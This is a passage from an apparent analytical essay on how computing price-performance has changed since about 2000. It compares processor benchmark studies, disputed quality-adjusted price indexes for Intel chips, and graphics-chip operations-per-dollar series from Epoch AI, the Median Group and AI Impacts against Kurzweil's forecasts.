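The mix of machines also affects measured growth. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that the slow growth came from cheap home computers with weak processors. In McCallum's table, however, such machines offered good value. The Osborne-1, a portable computer of 1981, cost about $31,000 per MIPS, against $496,000 for IBM's 3081 mainframe of the same year. These figures overstate the Osborne's advantage, because its 8-bit instructions did less work than the mainframe's 32-bit ones. Still, a list that included more small computers each year could show growth even if no type of computer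 had improved.

### "Still exponential" in 2014

The first two compilations end before or around the clock-speed stall, so only the other two cover the years after 2005. Muehlhauser and Rieber headed their discussion of computations per dollar "still exponential". They could not find the sources behind Kurzweil's updated chart of 2012, so they added figures from hardware websites such as Tom's Hardware and CPU-World to Koh and Magee's series and corrected for inflation. In the combined series, MIPS per dollar rose by 3.5 powers of ten from 2000 to 2014. AI Impacts accepted that average rate of growth but noted that the data appear to decline sharply in the last few years and seem to include only central processors (CPUs), not graphics chips.

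The two readings are compatible, because the 14-year average doesn't show what happened at the end of the period. If price-performance had stopped growing in 2010, it would have had to grow tenfold every 2.9 years over the previous decade to produce that average, faster than any other compilation found for a long stretch. A few flat years would also be hard to see, as on Kurzweil's charts. Muehlhauser and Rieber pointed out that Kurzweil used "exponential" loosely and Tuomi strictly. If the late decline is real, Muehlhauser and Rieber's heading is true only in the loose sense. They also expected dark silicon, the part of a chip that must stay switched off to keep within its power limit, to put pressure on the trend.

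Their data file could settle the question, but AI Impacts marked it unavailable, so growth rates before and after 2005 have to come from other sources.

The Wikipedia list continues past 2005, and AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* includes a copy from November 2017. The doubling times below are based on that copy's inflation-adjusted prices.

| Period | Price of one gigaFLOPS, 2013 dollars | Doubling time |
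|---|---|---|
| 1997 to August 2003 | $42,000 to $100 | about 0.7 years |
| August 2003 to August 2007 | $100 to $52 | 4.2 years |
| August 2007 to March 2011 | $52 to $1.80 | 0.7 years |
| March 2011 to January 2015 | $1.80 to $0.08 | 0.9 years |
| January 2015 to October 2017 | $0.08 to $0.03 | 1.9 years |

Progress almost stops around the stall, then resumes at its earlier pace when the list moves from clusters of ordinary processors to graphics cards. AI Impacts called the list dubious. Its performance figures appear to mix measured speeds with theoretical peaks, so some of the jump after 2007 may come from the change in measure. AI Impacts also spent about half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 price and could not. That price was less than a tenth of the prices it found itself.

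The last entry is a $2,050 computer with three graphics cards, listed at 75 trillion FP16 operations per second. The same computer does 38 trillion in FP32, which the earlier graphics-card entries appear to use. At the FP32 rate, one gigaFLOPS costs 5.4 cents, and the doubling time since January 2015 becomes about five years.

The list's early entries are no more reliable. AI Impacts' 2015 page shows a fall of 14 powers of ten since 1961, but the 2017 copy shows only 12.3 over the same period. The two versions match for the years after 1997, so Wikipedia's editors probably changed the older entries. The difference alone lengthens the time for a tenfold fall from 3.9 to 4.4 years.

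### Processors before and after 2005

The Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton provide a better test in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), which applies Nordhaus's approach to CPUs alone for 2000 to 2022. They used results from SPEC, an industry body whose benchmarks consist of real applications, and linked the 2000, 2006 and 2017 editions through machines tested on more than one. SPEC scores whole-number and floating-point arithmetic separately. For each, a "speed" score measures how fast a system finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time, which reflects the benefit of extra cores.

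For prices, they averaged figures from three websites, using archived copies of one of them to recover past prices, and converted everything to 2021 dollars. They then fitted a line to the base-10 logarithm of cost per unit of performance and let its slope change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because of the end of Dennard scaling. Their table lists the slopes as percentages, but the figures are hundredths of a power of ten, so a listed "25%" a year means cost falls by 44% a year. The slopes convert to the following doubling times for performance per dollar.

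| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Whole numbers, one task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating-point, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating-point, one task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | shrinking |

Doubling times lengthened after 2005 on all four benchmarks. The change is statistically significant on all but the single-task whole-number benchmark, where growth after 2015 is also too small to distinguish from zero. The two many-task benchmarks matter more here because their scores rise with the parallel hardware that chip makers turned to after the stall. Even on these, the doubling time more than doubled. On the many-task whole-number benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.0 to 1.5 years before 2005 and 2.4 to 3.2 years over the next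 decade.

Yet Coyle and Hampton state in their abstract that the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The abstract of the journal version, Coyle and Hampton (2023), *21st century progress in computing*, moves the date to 2010, and Hampton (2023), *Twenty first century progress in computing*, a summary for their institute, mentions "a slight slowdown around 2010". Coyle and Hampton's own regressions don't support the claim that nothing slowed before either date. Many-task scores kept rising at about the same rate until 2015, but performance per dollar did not. Adding graphics chips to the index doesn't remove the change, since under all three of their assumptions about how much computing had moved to graphics chips, the doubling time still goes from about 1.5 years before 2005 to 3 years or more in the next decade.

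The exact date of the slowdown remains uncertain because the study set the break at 2005 instead of estimating it. If growth had stayed fast until 2010 and then fallen steeply, the regression would still show a slower average for 2005–2015. The fast period before the break is also only five years long. SPEC's results come mainly from servers, and the study priced machines with several chips by multiplying the price of one chip, which probably overstates the cost.

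These results are not quite comparable with the older compilations, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced processors. The many-task benchmarks still show less growth than Muehlhauser and Rieber's MIPS series. For integer calculations, they imply a gain of about 2.3 powers of ten between 2000 and 2014, against 3.5 in the MIPS series. Part of that gap may come from the way the two halves of the MIPS series were joined. The last machines in the earlier half, from Koh and Magee, include complete systems like the AlphaServer, so if the later points price only the processor, the series jumps where the halves meet.

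The slowdown looks more severe against some baselines than others. On the many-task benchmarks, performance per dollar grew 27% to 29% a year between 2005 and 2015. That is far below Nordhaus's 80% for the 1980s and 1990s but close to the 30% in Sandberg and Bostrom's slowest period. From 2015 to 2022, growth was only 10% to 12% a year.

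## Quality-adjusted price indexes for processors

Coyle and Hampton divided processor prices by benchmark scores. Statistical agencies usually measure the same thing with a quality-adjusted price index, which falls when the same performance gets cheaper. Two studies of Intel's processor prices used such indexes and reached opposite conclusions about the years after 2004. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling*, found that prices kept falling by more than 40% a year. Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that the decline slowed markedly.

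### Two ways to hold quality constant

A matched-model index compares each chip's price only with that same chip's earlier price, then averages the changes across chips sold in both periods. A new chip doesn't enter the index until it has a price in two successive periods. This works well if makers cut the prices of old chips whenever a better one appears, because the cut reflects how much buyers value the improvement.

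A hedonic index instead estimates by regression what buyers pay for each feature of a product. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) names the economist Zvi Griliches as one of the method's pioneers. For chips on sale in two adjacent years, the simplest version is

ln P = a + b ln S + δD,

where P is a chip's price, S is its benchmark score, and D is 0 for first-year prices and 1 for second-year prices. The coefficient b measures how steeply price rises with speed. The coefficient δ measures the change in the price of a chip of given speed, so the index changes by e^δ − 1.

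Suppose a maker sells a basic chip with a score of 100 for $100 and a fast one with a score of 200 for $200. A year later it launches replacements at the same two prices with scores of 125 and 250, and leaves the old chips' list prices unchanged. Buyers now get 25% more speed at each price, so a unit of speed costs 20% less. But a matched-model index covers only the two old chips, so it shows no change. If the maker does this every year, the index stays flat. If it had cut the old chips to $80 and $160, the index would have fallen by the correct 20%.

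A hedonic regression on each chip's price in its launch year gives b = 1 and a 20% fall, which is correct. Adding the old chips at their unchanged second-year prices reduces the estimated fall to 10%. A hedonic index can therefore also miss part of the improvement, depending on which prices it includes.

Intel launched the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price, according to *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024). Both chips had four cores, the same amount of cache (fast on-chip memory) and the same power rating, but the newer one had a base clock of 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7.

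### The official index

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index tracks the prices that producers receive, and it long included a matched-model series for microprocessors. The table gives Flamm's calculations of the yearly rates of decline in that series. The last column converts each rate into the time the price of an unchanged chip takes to halve.

| Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
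|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 50% | 1.0 year |
| 1999–2004 | 49% | 1.0 year |
| 2005–2007 | 38% | 1.5 years |
| 2007–2011 | 11% | 6 years |
| 2011 to early 2015 | 3% | 23 years |

The Bureau stopped publishing the series in 2015, apparently over confidentiality.

Taken literally, the index shows that progress in processors had almost stopped, but Byrne and colleagues argued that much of the slowdown came from a change in Intel's pricing. Intel cut the list price within a year of launch for every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of later ones. Their own matched-model index, built from Intel's desktop list prices, closely followed the official one, falling 50% a year in 2000–2004 and 5% a year in 2009–2013.

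They also argued, without a regression, that better chips would have had to launch at higher prices if the price of constant quality had stopped falling. Instead, the average list price of newly launched chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Over 2004–2013, their average SPEC score for many tasks rose 29% a year. These rates imply that performance per dollar of the average new chip doubled about every 1.9 years. With the 41% yearly gain in SPEC scores for 2000–2004, the same calculation gives 1.5 years. The official index therefore exaggerated the slowdown, but some slowdown remains even in this rough estimate. Part of the gain may come from a shift towards cheaper models, since the average launch price of the chips with SPEC scores fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013.

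### An index that kept falling

For their hedonic index, Byrne and colleagues used Intel's list prices for trays of 1,000 desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. They matched 177 models, about half of the total, to SPEC's single-task "speed" scores. They ran a separate regression for each pair of adjacent years, so b could change over time, and linked the results.

The preferred version of the index uses only each chip's first four quarterly prices. Intel may give some buyers growing discounts on older chips, in which case list prices overstate what those buyers pay. If buyers do pay list prices, few will want an old chip that costs as much as a better new one, but an index without sales figures still gives the old chip full weight. Using only early prices reduces the error in both cases.

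The table shows the average yearly fall in each index. The versions based on chip features replace the SPEC score with clock speed, number of cores, power rating and four other specifications.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| SPEC score, early prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
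| Chip features, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Chip features, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |

All five indexes fell quickly before 2004, when Intel still cut the prices of old chips. After that, the choice of quality measure matters most. The chip-features regression implied that quality rose very little after 2004 and not at all after 2010, much like clock speed. Byrne and colleagues trusted the SPEC scores instead, because they thought it implausible that the scores were so wrong or that buyers placed almost no value on extra speed for a decade.

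Prices fell by an average of 42% a year over 2009–2013, but the rate varied widely. The yearly coefficients imply a fall of 64% between 2010 and 2011 but only 22% between 2012 and 2013. Without 2010–2011, the average fall is about 32% a year.

### Cheaper speed and faster chips

When the index falls 42% in a year, the speed that a fixed price buys rises by much less than 72%. In the regressions for 2009–2013, b is between 2.6 and 2.9, so a chip that was 10% faster cost about 30% more. When price rises that steeply with speed, a small gain in speed at a given price produces a large fall in the price of a given speed. If δ is the yearly change in the log price of a given speed, the log of the speed that a fixed price buys grows by only −δ/b a year.

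The next table applies this conversion to each year's coefficients from the preferred index.

| | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of a given speed to halve | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Time for the speed at a given price to double | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |

The study that reported no slowdown does show one when its results are restated as what a fixed budget buys. Kurzweil's forecasts of what $1,000 would buy correspond to the second row. Coyle and Hampton's single-task scores also show slower growth after 2005, although the doubling times are somewhat longer.

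The conversion is only as accurate as the estimates of b, which are rough in the early years, when b jumps from about 1 to more than 3. The regressions explain less than half of the variation in prices on average. The longer doubling time after 2004 partly reflects the very fast fall in prices between 2000 and 2001. Without that year, the 2000–2004 doubling time would be 2.6 years, close to the figure for the next period.

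### Flamm's case for a slowdown

Flamm began with manufacturing costs. Until the mid-1990s, chip makers introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, and each generation halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, this halving reduces the cost of a transistor by 21% a year. When the industry moved to a two-year cycle, the expected decline increased to almost 30% a year.

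By Intel's published figures, its cost per transistor fell 14% to 18% a year between 2002 and 2012 and 22% a year over the next two years. Over the whole period it fell to 11% of its starting level, so transistors per dollar doubled about every 3.8 years instead of every two. Each generation up to 2012 cut the area of a transistor by 38% instead of 50%, while the cost of processing silicon rose 5% to 8% a year. Makers had earlier offset such increases by moving to larger silicon wafers, but the next size, which they expected around 2012, had not arrived by 2020. Flamm found it odd that Intel's area figures shrank by exactly the same percentage in every generation up to 2012, and suspected that they were long-run estimates rather than measurements.

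Other evidence also suggested that chip prices were falling more slowly. Prices for finished wafers from contract manufacturers fell 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010, according to an index that Byrne helped build. In the five years to 2016, memory chip prices generally fell at most half as fast as in earlier decades. Chip designers complained that the manufacturing generation of around 2012 had raised their cost per transistor. Nvidia and AMD skipped it for their graphics chips, staying with the generation they had adopted in 2011 until 2016.

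Performance growth slowed too. Flamm fitted trends to SPEC scores for Intel's desktop processors, and the table gives some of the resulting yearly growth rates.

| Benchmark | 1995–2000 | 2000–2004 | 2005–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, one task | 58% | 33% | 17% |
| Floating-point, one task | 64% | 34% | 25% |
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 62% | 47% | 25% |
| Floating-point, many tasks | 72% | 40% | 25% |

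Growth from 2013 to 2016 was almost the same as in 2005–2012. These figures exclude price, but they make it harder to believe that the gains from buying a new processor continued at the old pace.

Flamm's matched-model index for Intel desktop chips fell more than 60% a year in the late 1990s and less than 10% a year after 2009. Because that index has the same weakness as the official one, he also built a hedonic index using a long list of chip features, and again found a marked slowdown in price declines.

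### Why the two studies disagree

Flamm's approach differs most from that of Byrne and colleagues in how it measures quality. He thought the continued fast decline in their preferred index was most likely an artefact of omitted variables. He argued that even a benchmark score that measures performance perfectly cannot replace a chip's features, because some features affect what the chip costs to make. For instance, chips that can run at the highest clock speeds are scarcer, since makers have to find them by testing large batches. He also found that a handful of features explain 99% of the variation in benchmark scores, which weakens the claim that features cannot capture performance.

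The speed score can miss large differences between chips. Intel's i3-6100, i7-4790K and i7-5960X scored 73, 71 and 72 on it, but they cost $117, $339 and $999, had two, four and eight cores, and had many-task scores of 132, 183 and 328. Byrne and colleagues had said the many-task score gave very similar results. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics repeated their regression on Intel's public data for 2009–2013, prices fell 45% a year with the speed score but only 30% with the many-task score. With both scores and seven chip features, they fell 9%. The Bureau tried all 512 combinations of these nine variables, and the speed score alone gave the fastest fall.

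These results show that Byrne and colleagues' preferred index is fragile, but they do not settle how fast performance per dollar grew. The yearly coefficients from the Bureau's first two regressions imply that performance at a given price doubled every 3.3 years on the speed score and every 3.2 years on the many-task score. The two price indexes differ mainly because price rises less steeply with the many-task score. A doubling time of about three years for 2009–2013 is therefore better supported than either index alone suggests.

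Adding more features to a hedonic regression can create an error in the opposite direction. Flamm's regression has a separate term for each chip design, such as Intel's Haswell or Ivy Bridge. When a design appears only in the second of two periods, its term can absorb any improvement in value it brings. The estimated price change then depends mostly on designs sold in both periods, whose list prices may not have changed. With enough such terms, a hedonic index starts to behave like a matched-model index.

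Researchers also disagree about list prices. Flamm compared them with prices from a retail website and found no clear change in their relationship after 2006. Byrne and colleagues replied that this is weak evidence about large buyers, who may get discounts that small shops do not. They cited a report that Intel paid the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion in rebates in 2003–2007. A constant percentage discount doesn't affect the price trend, but a growing one would make actual prices fall faster than a list-price index shows.

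The years each study covers also affect the comparison. Byrne and colleagues cover 2000 to 2013, starting after the fastest growth in processor performance and only four years before clock speeds stalled, which is too short a period for a reliable baseline. Flamm's performance data run from 1995 to 2016, so he compares later years with the exceptional growth of the late 1990s.

### Later indexes and their limits

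The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a hedonic method for desktop processors with its data for January 2018 (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018). Its version compares adjacent quarters, uses the PassMark benchmark and leaves out chips more than 15 months old. Applied to past data, the method shows quality-adjusted prices falling by an average of about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017, a rate that halves the price in six years. With this adjustment for desktop chips, the official processor index would have fallen 39% between January 2009 and March 2015 instead of 31%. So Byrne and colleagues were right that the official index had missed some progress, but by the Bureau's estimate it had missed far less than they thought. Byrne called the switch a "highly commendable change" in *Discussion of "A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors"*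 (2017). From January 2024, the Bureau also added a statistical correction to its estimates for desktop, notebook and server processors (*PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*, 2024).

Adams and Sawyer tested several hedonic formulas on simulated data modelled on Intel's prices. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, a matched-model index showed no change, while the hedonic indexes fell by 1.7% to 2.1%. No formula could be singled out as the true one. The simplest regression had the smallest errors of the hedonic formulas in small samples, because its results varied least from sample to sample.

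Their data also allow a check without a regression. For Intel processors priced between $200 and $299, the average PassMark score rose 3.2-fold, from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, which is a doubling time of 6.4 years. For processors between $300 and $399, the doubling time was 6.3 years. These averages include older models still on sale and do not adjust for inflation, but the doubling times are much closer to the Bureau's estimate than to a yearly price fall of 42%.

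Prices of whole computers also fit a slowdown. Flamm reports that official prices of desktops and laptops fell up to 40% a year in the late 1990s and mostly 10% to 20% a year by the mid-2010s. Byrne and colleagues recognized that this was hard to reconcile with their own finding that processor prices kept falling fast. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* quotes them asking why computer prices had not followed. They suspected that the official computer indexes also had measurement problems.

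Even an accurate price index can mislead about technology, since prices also depend on competition and profit margins. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, two of whom also worked on the disputed index, warned against treating changes in chip prices as changes in the pace of technology, even over moderately long periods. This matters less for measuring what a dollar buys, because a buyer benefits from a price cut whatever its cause.

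The indexes also largely exclude the hardware that took over much of the heaviest computing. Byrne and colleagues studied Intel desktop processors, as did Flamm. SPEC designed its processor tests to limit the influence of graphics hardware, and the Bureau's regression counts only graphics units built into the processor. When a user moves a calculation from a processor to a separate graphics card, none of these series captures the gain in operations per dollar.

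## Graphics chips measured at launch prices

To capture the gains that processor price indexes leave out, researchers have mostly used a simpler method. They divide a graphics chip's peak FP32 speed, taken from the maker's data sheet, by its launch price and plot the result against the release date. Each card enters the data once, at its release, regardless of how many were sold.

They then fit a straight line to the logarithms, as Del Sozzo and colleagues do, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

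b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t is the release date, y is the base-10 logarithm of a card's price-performance and a bar marks an average. The doubling time is 0.301 / b. Without logarithms, the newest cards would decide the result, because a 10% miss on a card with 50 billion operations per dollar is ten times the entire value of a card with 0.5 billion. With logarithms, a card at half the trend pulls on the line as hard as a card at twice the trend.

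The standard error of the slope is roughly σ / (s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the cards around the trend line, s is the standard deviation of their release dates and n is the number of cards. Several hundred cards released over 15 years can therefore give a precise slope even when individual cards lie far from the line.

### The Median Group's estimate

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, collected data on 223 Nvidia and AMD graphics chips and estimated that FP32 operations per dollar doubled every 1.5 years. The National Research Council committee had given the same doubling time for pre-2004 processor performance, so if the estimate was right, graphics chips had kept up that pace.

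A member of the Median Group explained in an online discussion that the group had weighted each point in its fit by the square root of the point's value, because the points did not look straight on a logarithmic chart. A card with 100 times the price-performance of another counts ten times as much, so the result mostly describes the newer cards. If the trend really is curved, no single doubling time fits the whole period, and the estimated doubling time depends on the weights.

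Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, found problems in the estimates and reported them to the Median Group, which corrected them. Epoch AI did not say what the problems were. It later dropped all the cards from before 2006 because makers had not published FLOP/s for most of them, so it was unclear where the Median Group's speeds came from. Of the 15 entries on Epoch AI's list of older chips, only the one in the Xbox 360 games console had a published figure. Epoch AI also thought that the early points looked "fishy" on the chart.

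Its other reason was that the older chips were a different kind of product. General-purpose graphics chips did not exist until 2005, and Nvidia released CUDA, its software for running ordinary calculations on them, in 2007. Before that, a card's arithmetic speed was of little use for anything but graphics.

Early points strongly affect a fitted line because they lie far from the average date. If the Median Group's speeds for the oldest cards were too low, its line was too steep and its doubling time too short.

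### Epoch AI's 2022 study

Epoch AI combined the Median Group's data with data on 413 chips that Sun and colleagues published in 2019. It removed duplicates and near-identical versions of the same product, such as Nvidia's K40c and K40d. This left 470 chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. The table gives Epoch AI's results for FP32 operations per second per dollar. The last column shows the gain that each doubling time would produce over 15 years.

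| Chips | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 69 times |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 152 times |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 34 times |

Epoch AI considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the most reliable estimate and thought anything below 2 or above 3 years implausible. Its FP16 estimate, based on 91 chips, was not significantly different.

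Epoch AI identified the machine-learning chips from 75 papers on milestone AI models. The models used 42 different graphics chips, 26 of which were in Epoch AI's data. The faster growth in this group may have little to do with the hardware. Its older chips offered middling value and its newest were among the best, which makes the trend line steeper. Epoch AI suggested that laboratories had begun to spend more on top chips. With only 26 chips, the interval around the estimate is wide enough to include the result for all 470.

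Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years in the same data, slightly faster than speed per dollar. The difference implies that the average launch price rose by a little under 2% a year, about as fast as US consumer prices. Almost all the improvement therefore came from faster chips at similar real prices. Epoch AI does not mention adjusting the prices for inflation. If it did not, speed per dollar doubled about every 2.3 years in constant dollars.

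Many chips have a published speed but no recorded price, which could bias the result. Epoch AI checked this by fitting a line to the speeds of 1,848 chips, including those without prices, and found almost the same trend, though the chips with known prices tended to be faster than the rest.

### The average card and the best buy

The best-value chips improved more slowly than chips in general. At the two doubling times, the best chip's lead over the average one halves over 15 years. This can happen if poor-value chips catch up, or if makers stop selling them.

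It can also happen because of how Epoch AI chose the chips. Its best-value series, which it calls "top" chips, takes the chip with the most operations per dollar in each month. The best of a large group usually beats the average by more than the best of a small group does. The width of Epoch AI's interval suggests that a typical chip lies a factor of about 3.5 above or below the line. With that much scatter, the best of twelve chips would be about eight times as good as the average, and the best of four about four times as good. So if the number of chips released per month fell from twelve to four, the best-value series would fall by half relative to the average without any change in the technology. The data contain about eight chips for each one selected, but Epoch AI does not say how the number changed over time.

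The gap between the two series is not certain either. Epoch AI calls it statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap slightly.

The best-value series is a better test of Kurzweil's forecasts than the average series, because he predicted what $1,000 would buy and a sensible buyer looks for the best deal. The average includes cards that are poor value for computing. A running record like Koh and Magee's would be ideal, because the best value in Epoch AI's monthly series can fall from one month to the next. Still, the best-value doubling time of 2.95 years is a fairer comparison with his forecasts than the average series' 2.46 years. Both are well over twice the doubling time of about one year on his curve for this period.

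The graphics cards with the most operations per dollar are not always the best choice for large projects. Readers of the study noticed that AI researchers did not use these cards. One reply was that large clusters of cheap consumer cards are impractical, mainly because each card has too little memory.

### Objections to the fit

One reader objected that Epoch AI reported doubling times to three digits although the points on its chart scattered over more than a factor of ten. That much scatter does not rule out a precise slope, because random deviations largely cancel across 470 chips. But the third digit means little, because the interval around the estimate is half a year wide.

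A more serious objection is that the points before 2008 seemed to follow a different pattern. The same reader judged by eye that the doubling time after 2008 was more than four years. With a four-year doubling time, price-performance would grow about 9.5-fold from 2008 to 2021. The fitted line rises 69-fold from 2006 to 2021, so price-performance would have had to grow about sevenfold in the first two years. That is possible, because makers were then turning graphics chips into general-purpose ones. A commenter on the Median Group's data made a similar point about an unusually fast stretch from 2007 to 2012.

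Some other estimates also suggest slower growth after 2008. Epoch AI itself quotes a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated a doubling time of 3 to 4 years for roughly 2008 to 2018. AI Impacts made a best-value series from release prices, in which price-performance took about 12.5 years to grow tenfold, a doubling time of 3.8 years. Fitting the later chips separately would test the objection directly, but Epoch AI published its code without its data.

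One of the study's authors later conceded that the results were accurate in a narrow sense but could mislead, because FP32 speeds do not reflect tensor units or the shorter number formats that AI work now uses. Another reader had warned that a new generation of manufacturing might raise the cost per transistor. The authors tentatively thought the trend was more likely to slow down than to speed up.

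### Later versions of the series

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) repeated the analysis with a new set of chips used in notable AI work since 2010. FP32 operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the 33 chips with prices, and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. The first figure had a range of 1.6 to 2.9 years, which Epoch AI calculated by fitting a line to each of 1,000 random samples of its chips and discarding the highest and lowest 5% of results.

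This study counted the operations that a dollar buys over two years of use, instead of operations per second per dollar. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so the change multiplies every value by the same number and does not affect the growth rate. The best chip on this measure was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card from November 2022. It delivered 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, or about 67 billion operations per second per dollar.

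Some of the prices are estimates rather than launch prices. For chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's own AI chips, Epoch AI estimated a purchase price from Google Cloud's rental prices on 3 July 2023, assuming a 40% profit margin. If Google had cut the rental price of an older chip since its release, this method would overstate the chip's price-performance at launch and so understate growth.

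Epoch AI's hardware database covers more than 180 AI chips. It takes chip speeds from data sheets, and some of its release prices from news coverage and price archives. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, but that figure weights chips by what buyers spent on them. An earlier figure of 30% a year for leading AI chips includes the cost of the server around each chip.

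Our World in Data continues the launch-price series in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's database and converts prices to 2024 dollars. It includes only graphics chips used to train major AI models or designed for machine learning. Our World in Data described the speeds as benchmark results in October 2025, but as theoretical peaks in the 2026 version of the page. The later description fits Epoch AI's database, which takes its speeds from data sheets.

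*A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026) tracks the highest price-performance reached to date in this series of 51 chips released between June 2008 and December 2023. That record rose about 100-fold, from roughly 500 million operations per second per dollar for Nvidia's GTX 280 in 2008 to more than 50 billion for the RX 7900 XTX. Its doubling time was 2.2 years, much shorter than in Epoch AI's best-value series. Ponce describes slow growth for a decade, then a sharp acceleration after 2017.

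The acceleration probably comes in large part from the choice of chips. At the average pace, the best chip on the AI list would have offered about 9 billion operations per second per 2024 dollar in mid-2017, and less if growth was fastest afterwards. But AI Impacts found a 2017 card that cost 3 cents per billion operations per second, or about 27 billion per 2024 dollar, and nobody claimed its $20 reward for finding a cheaper one. The best value on the whole market in 2017 was therefore about three times that of the best chip on the AI list. Much of the list's later rise is AI hardware reaching a price-performance that other cards already offered.

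### Consumer cards since 2022

The RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card from 2022, offers about twice as many operations per dollar as the 2017 card, so the record took roughly five years to double.

Cheaper cards did somewhat better. The online essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds AMD's RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart for 2023. The card peaks at 21.4 trillion operations per second and cost $269.99 at the time, so a dollar bought 79 billion operations per second. After inflation, that is close to three times the 2017 record, a doubling time of about four years. Epoch AI's best-value pace, a doubling every 2.95 years, would have produced a fourfold gain over those six years, and its average pace more than a fivefold gain.

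This check is rough because three cents is a rounded figure, and the rounding alone could put the RX 7600 result anywhere between about 3.5 and 5 years. The RX 7600 price was also a selling price, which may have been lower than the launch price, but a discount would make progress look faster and so cannot explain the slowdown. On this evidence, the consumer cards of 2022 and 2023 fell behind the earlier trend.

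The Our World in Data series of launch prices includes no chips released after December 2023, and no chip in it set a new record in the 13 months after the RX 7900 XTX came out. That gap is too short to be much evidence of a slowdown, since even a steady trend has pauses between chip generations.

The FP32 speed of AI chips has almost stopped growing. Epoch AI lists 67 trillion FP32 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 of September 2022 and 80 trillion for its Blackwell Ultra of August 2025, a gain of about 20% in three years. The earlier pace of doubling every 2.3 years would have produced a gain of about 140%. The Blackwell Ultra is also slightly slower in FP32 than Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer card from 2022. Nvidia has focused on shorter number formats, so FP32 speed is now a poor measure of the value of its AI chips.

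### The missing years before the stall

Launch prices of graphics chips cannot show whether price-performance slowed after 2005, because the usable data begin in 2006. The earlier figures needed for comparison have to come from processors.

On Coyle and Hampton's many-task benchmarks, processor performance per dollar doubled every 1.2 years in 2000–2005 and about every 2.9 years over the next decade. Graphics chip performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a little faster than for processors in that later decade but only about half as fast as for processors in 2000–2005. The comparison is loose because the processor figures use benchmark scores and the graphics figures use peak speeds.

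The 2.46-year doubling time also leaves out the one-time gain from moving a calculation from a central processor to a graphics chip. Suppose that gain was fivefold in 2006, or 2.3 doublings. Fifteen years of improvement at 2.46 years per doubling would add another 6.1, bringing the average doubling time down to 1.8 years. With a tenfold gain, it would be 1.6 years, close to the pace before the stall. Neither Epoch AI nor Our World in Data measures this gain, which depends largely on how well a program splits into parallel pieces.

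## Graphics chips measured at the prices buyers paid

AMD's Radeon HD 5850 graphics card launched at $259, but AI Impacts found it on sale for about $185 in March 2011. Nvidia's RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and by October 2026 it cost $9,400 in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). A launch-price series keeps these cards at their launch prices and leaves out resale, bulk deals and rental, so several groups have tried to measure what buyers paid.

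### AI Impacts' 2017 study

In late 2017, AI Impacts checked whether computing per dollar was still growing tenfold about every four years, the rate it had estimated for the previous quarter century. It looked only at graphics chips because they were far cheaper than other hardware for the same speed. The best price for graphics chips was about 3 cents per billion FP32 operations per second. For a billion operations per second, the cheapest ordinary processor it found cost about 71 cents, measured on a benchmark, and leading supercomputers cost around $3.

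AI Impacts used two datasets. The first, from Wikipedia, combined peak speeds with what seemed to be launch prices. The best price-performance available improved by between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten years. That is a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3 to 4.8 years.

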